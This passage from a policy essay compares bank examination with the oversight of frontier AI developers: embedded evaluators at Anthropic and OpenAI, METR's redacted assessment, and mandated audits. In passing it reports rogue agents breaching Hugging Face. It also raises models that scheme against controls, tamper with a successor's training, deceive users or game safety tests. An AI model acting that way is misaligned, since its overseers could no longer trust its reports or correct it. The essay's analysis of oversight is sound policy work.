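- which data and other systems it can reach
- what actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

A bank's inventory of AI systems may also record where each one came from. These records would fill some of the gaps that a supplier's secrecy leaves, because the bank can describe an agent's permissions precisely without knowing anything about how the agent was trained.

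The word "may" is deliberate, because the framework sets no expectations for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that banks need not assess themselves against it. An examiner can use the framework to think of questions but can't cite it as a standard that the bank failed to meet.

### A good template or a missing one?

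Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely, even though the recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. The exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 left examiners' general powers intact, which supports his argument.

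American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework fitted large language models badly and slowed careful banks down, but points out that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and challenges its AI, and the bank will have to guess what answer would satisfy them. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

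The OCC's November framework partly answers this criticism. Banks can now read the questions in advance, but they still can't tell how much evidence is enough, because the framework only lists considerations. Harker seems right that examiners can find out how a bank uses AI, but that doesn't show that the agencies' approach to model risk suits generative AI. The agencies had developed that approach for 15 years and still left generative AI out of it.

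### What supervisors could get through the banks

Combining the banks' contracts with the Bank Service Company Act would give supervisors a useful but lopsided view of a developer.

| Material | From the bank | From the developer, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and terms of service | Yes | Yes, for covered services |
| Notices of incidents | Yes, if they disrupt the bank's service | Yes, on the same condition |
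| Tests on the bank's own tasks | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's general safety tests | Only what it publishes or agrees to share | Possibly, if they bear on the service |
| Training data and records | Rarely | Doubtful and untested |
| Weights | No, unless the bank downloads them | Very doubtful |
| Models in internal use only | No | No |

Incident notices illustrate the problem. Anand and colleagues mention a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved rogue agents developed by OpenAI. An AI supervisor would want to know about that at once. Under the banking rule, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it also disrupted a service OpenAI provided to a bank.

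The access also depends on what a developer sells and to whom. A developer could avoid it by refusing to sell to banks, or by selling only weights that customers run themselves. Losing banks as customers would be expensive for a developer that sells a lot to the financial industry, but one that mainly uses its models for its own research would lose little.

For the companies that stay, the agencies could at least use the 30-day notices to learn which banks depend on which developer, without new examinations. If 40 banks used one model to screen payments, officials could ask all 40 for their test results after an update and check whether the same fault appeared everywhere. This would help protect banks, but it would begin only after the developer had finished training the model, used it internally and put it on sale.

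## Embedded evaluators at AI companies compared with bank examiners

Some frontier AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wrote that this "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees.

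Embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners more in where they work than in what they can do. Examiners get their powers from statute, so the New York Fed kept all of its powers when it stopped placing teams in banks' offices. Anthropic's evaluators have no statutory powers.

### The arrangements so far

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive material but cannot veto a report (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

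These terms are better than the ones METR worked under earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

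Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, close to the earlier middle estimate of $220 million for a government agency supervising five developers, so money is evidently not what prevents closer scrutiny.

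OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a promise like Amodei's in September. Two months later the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has a defined task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls.
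- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

The Goodfire arrangement looks least like an examination. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. A bank can't buy the OCC, although it can offer a job to an individual examiner.

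Under the remaining arrangement, which comes from the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the same companies set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. They will therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, so the deadline may change very little for some of the companies.

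### Who can refuse, publish and act

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | White House auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal statute | Anthropic's consent | Agreements with OpenAI | A nonbinding accord |
| What the company can refuse | Very little; lawyers dispute privileged papers | Anything, as far as the law is concerned | Requests for more access | Whatever its contract with the auditor leaves out |
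| Who pays | Banks, through fees, and the Federal Reserve's own income | METR raises its own money; Anthropic supplies equipment and space | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI supplies computing | The companies hire the auditors |
| Who may publish | The agency, which rarely does | METR, after redactions | The assessors, after redactions | Depends on the contract |
| After a bad finding | The agency can demand correction, then issue orders and fines | Publicity; Anthropic decides what to do | Publicity; OpenAI decides what to do | No penalty under the accord |
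| Can the company end the access? | No, short of giving up banking | Yes; no law prevents it | Yes, and the pilots expire anyway | Yes; no law prevents it |

The OpenAI agreements have the most detailed public terms, and they show how much a company can control when it writes the rules. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. They get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

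Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors about a manager would probably hesitate. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. A bank examiner, by contrast, can question a bank's officers under oath.

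Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The JPMorgan and Rabobank cases suggest that this is a serious gap, because investigators at both banks learned a great deal from material its writers never meant outsiders to read.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has agreed that Transluce should return in early 2027 with broader access. Apollo and Transluce also won the right, which bank examiners have never needed, to tell the public what limits they worked under and how those limits affected their conclusions. If OpenAI refuses Transluce a set of test results, for example, Transluce can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards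 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement, and it does give OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests.

The most damaging restriction is that Transluce may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But if Transluce found that an unreleased model routinely deceived its users, it could not tell the public or order OpenAI to do anything about it. A bank examiner would also keep such a finding from the public, but would send the bank a letter demanding a correction.

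### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most substantial product of this access so far. It considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build better models, its capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them, and most of the evidence about this is inside the company.

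METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agrees.

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That figure is consistent with the public statement,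 but a reader could easily have taken the statement to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This affects more than wording. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have shown this. It is also the kind of borderline result that the banking studies would lead one to check. (Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic shaded the figure.)

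Readers mostly have to take METR's word for its conclusions. METR could state the main ones freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

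METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, so a reader can't tell whether another careful evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the same documents.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the report. Anthropic's White (2026) replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

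A bank examiner can demand far more than METR saw but publishes almost nothing. The public seems to have learned more from METR in one month than it usually learns from years of bank examinations. But oversight bodies can also read examination files. GAO has studied the OCC's working papers, and an inspector general reviewed the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The Commons committee, by contrast, had to rely on a request that Anthropic could refuse.

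Secrecy also weakens an evaluator more than it weakens an examiner. An examiner's agency can make a bank correct a fault even if the finding never becomes public. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on persuading Anthropic's managers or the public, and each redaction makes the public harder to persuade.

Still, Anthropic's reason is a good one in this case. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. METR's work could also be checked without publishing the complete version. A second evaluator or a government institute could read it under secrecy rules and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. GAO is a similar outside reader of the OCC's files.

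### The argument over voluntary access

Voluntary access has the advantage of already existing. METR's staff were in Anthropic's offices about five weeks after Amodei's essay, and METR published its assessment three weeks later. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent longer than those two periods combined preparing an informal agreement that they never delivered. A statute like the one Wills proposes would have to pass a legislature, survive the developers' lawsuits and then be staffed.

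Few people can tell whether a developer's account of its training makes sense. Some of those who don't work for a developer already work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and not all of them would accept a government job. A single organisation can also assess several companies, as METR is doing at Anthropic and OpenAI, and so notice when one developer's practice is unusually weak.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release, as outside testers used to do, is too late. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the problem behind the recent attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before any release, for example by tampering with the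 training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending questions to a model.

That is a convincing argument for working inside the company from early in training. But it applies equally to a government examiner with a legal right to be there, so it does little to show that access should be voluntary.

Days after Amodei's essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw,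 and Gyges thinks the same standard might require METR to withdraw altogether.

METR can reply that it has no fees from this work to lose. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for it, although companies give METR access and free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Since Gyges wrote, it has also publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early-warning threshold.

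This is real evidence of independence, but Gyges could reply that METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and that this judgment matters more than their disagreement about a threshold and is harder for readers to check. Social ties can also soften an honest evaluator's judgment, as they can a bank examiner's. Bank agencies try to limit this with rotation and job bans. METR has taken a first step by disclosing its ties, and it could adopt similar rules.

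METR's staffing is closer to that of bank examiners than Gyges suggests. Its six evaluators are far fewer than the 21 or so examiners the New York Fed had for each of its largest firms, but only about two of those examiners specialised in models. However, those two could rely on the bank's own validators. If a developer has no comparable staff with the authority to stop a release, the six evaluators have to do much of the basic checking themselves.

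Gyges is right about authority. METR's defenders can only say that expelling it would be conspicuous and that customers and investors would draw their own conclusions. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), so a public quarrel with its evaluators would be expensive. But a damning report would be expensive too, and a company can limit access without expelling anyone, by letting a pilot expire or making the next one narrower. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but by November Transluce was telling the public that it would not have that access. OpenAI received some criticism for this but no penalty.

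Gyges goes further and suspects that the arrangement may be an attempt to evade oversight. The September essay is partly out of date on this point, because Amodei has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which would be odd if embedded evaluators were meant to keep the law away. The evaluators do not present their work as a replacement for law either. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot supplant other forms of oversight, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in decisions. However, the risk that Gyges describes does not require bad faith, because a legislator who hears that METR has six people inside Anthropic may sincerely conclude that the necessary oversight is already in place.

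### Private auditors with a legal mandate

An option between voluntary evaluators and government examiners is to require developers to submit to private auditors. A law would specify which companies need an audit and what the auditor must be able to see, and a government agency would license the auditors. The FRONTIER bill in Congress provides for independent audits of some kind.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels for specifying how thorough an audit should be. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the methods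 for the upper levels are not ready.

Transluce's six weeks with a few models belong near the bottom of the scale. METR's presence at Anthropic is more continuous, but its staff use Anthropic's equipment and tools, so a company determined to mislead them would have plenty of opportunity. Reaching the top would require precautions such as checking the model's cryptographic hash.

A mandate would add several features of bank examination. A developer could no longer refuse an audit or end an auditor's access after a bad report. The law could require developers to keep the records that auditors need, including old versions of their tests. It could also require auditors to send the complete report to the licensing agency and to notify the agency immediately of a serious danger. If such a law had covered METR's assessment, an official would have read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from everyone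 else.

A mandate would not give auditors all the powers of a bank examiner. Apollo wants embedded evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and Brundage and colleagues would also compare a company's practices with standards. Both approaches work well once a claim or standard exists, but a bank examiner can ask about something that appears in neither, because the statute covers "all the affairs of the bank". An auditor also can't order a correction. Without an agency that can, a mandated audit would end as METR's did, with a finding that the company is free to ignore.

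Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows the limits of private audits. KPMG gave the bank's financial statements a clean audit two weeks before it failed. KPMG's job was to check the statements, not to predict a run, but depositors who saw the clean audit could hardly be expected to know that. A certificate for an AI developer could mislead the developer's customers in the same way.

Payment is the part of the design most likely to go wrong, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as with Britain's skilled-person reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at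 random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI law could copy this almost exactly. Five developers might each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and the agency would assign auditors from a licensed list for three years at a time. No auditor could then lose work by displeasing a developer. But with so few qualified organisations, the assignment could not be very random, and the agency's staff would need to know enough to recheck the results. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI model's intentions, because an inspector can measure the smoke again.

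Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that the company trained the model to do well on that test. Cotra worries that standards will never develop if the public has to rely on opaque judgments, and METR's redacted assessment is a fair example of such a judgment.

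Her objection is a reason not to license a fixed set of tests now, since a developer could satisfy a weak checklist and advertise the result. It is a weaker reason not to mandate access. A legislature could first specify what auditors may see, who pays them and who reads their full reports, and let auditors choose their methods until some prove better than others. American bank supervision developed in roughly that order. Congress gave examiners access to all of a bank's affairs in the nineteenth century, and the OCC did not issue its bulletin on validating models until 2000.
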